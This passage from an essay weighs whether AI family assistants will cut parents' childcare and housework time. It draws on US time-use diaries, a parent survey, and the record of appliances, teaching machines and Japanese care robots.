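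None of these changes is close to a 27% fall. Shopping, which includes the task the experts thought easiest to automate, hardly changed. Household management, the category closest to what AI family assistants do, rose slightly.

The comparison can rule out a large time saving but not a modest one. Parents in the Lurie Children's survey thought AI saved them 58 minutes a week, or about 8 minutes a day. Secondary childcare time changes by nearly that much from year to year without any obvious cause. It fell from 5.25 hours a day in 2022 to 5.12 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent caring for household children in 2023*. It rose to 5.20 in 2024, according to the bureau's *Table 10. Time adults spent in primary activities while providing childcare*, and fell to 5.08 in 2025. The bureau's survey also had about 2,000 fewer interviews in 2025 than in 2022, and the government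 shutdown left a gap in it that autumn.

Other factors may also have hidden an effect. The number of people working from home varied from year to year, food prices changed, and many families hadn't yet tried AI at home. A better test would compare the diaries of parents who use AI with those of similar parents who don't, but the survey doesn't record who uses it.

### How far the record applies to AI

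There are good reasons to expect AI to do better than the machines in the table. A film can't answer a question, and Skinner's machines could only follow a fixed sequence. An AI tutor can find out what a child has misunderstood, and in some trials it has taught as well as an expert human. An AI assistant can also plan, so it could take over some of the work of running a household that appliances couldn't do. AI tools also keep improving after a family starts using them, unlike the earlier machines.

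The evidence from Japan is also old by the standards of AI. Wright finished his doctorate on care robots in 2018, and Eggleston and colleagues note that their 2017 data come from a time when most robots did only one task. Asia Times reports that China is rapidly expanding the market with cheaper, mass-produced robots.

One cause of the housewife's long hours, taking over the work of a maid or laundress, has also largely disappeared because few families now employ either. AI could still move work to parents in families that pay a tutor or rely on a grandmother, but most families have less paid help to lose than families did in 1918.

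Still, many of the machines in the record saved no time even though they worked. Vacuum cleaners cleaned carpets, but families then wanted cleaner homes. Carers thought Hug, which could lift a person, was a poor way to treat someone. A more capable machine would not necessarily change either response, and if AI makes it easy to give a child more help, parents may want to give more. When the experts in the 2023 study explained why care would be hard to automate, most of their reasons were also about people, including whether society would accept it, how it would affect children's development, and privacy. One called care "the very last thing society will ever accept as suitable for automated services."

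AI also reaches homes much as appliances did, through a family member who has to want it and often pay for it. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite Cowan's finding that families' choices depended on who controlled the budget and whose time they valued. They also cite a Japanese study in which women with higher incomes were more likely to have a dishwasher, while men's incomes made no difference. These findings suggest that adoption depends on each partner's preferences as well as on how much time the technology could save.

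The two sides are partly talking about different failures. A machine that couldn't do the job, such as film used in place of a teacher, is weak evidence about an AI that can. But when a machine did the job and people still worked as long, the same could happen with AI. Past experience is therefore a better guide to how families will use AI than to what AI will be able to do.

The warning seems weakest for chores like cleaning and paperwork. In Wright's care home, the staff who refused to let a robot lift residents were happy to let one mop the floor. Many parents would probably be just as happy to let a machine take over school forms completely.
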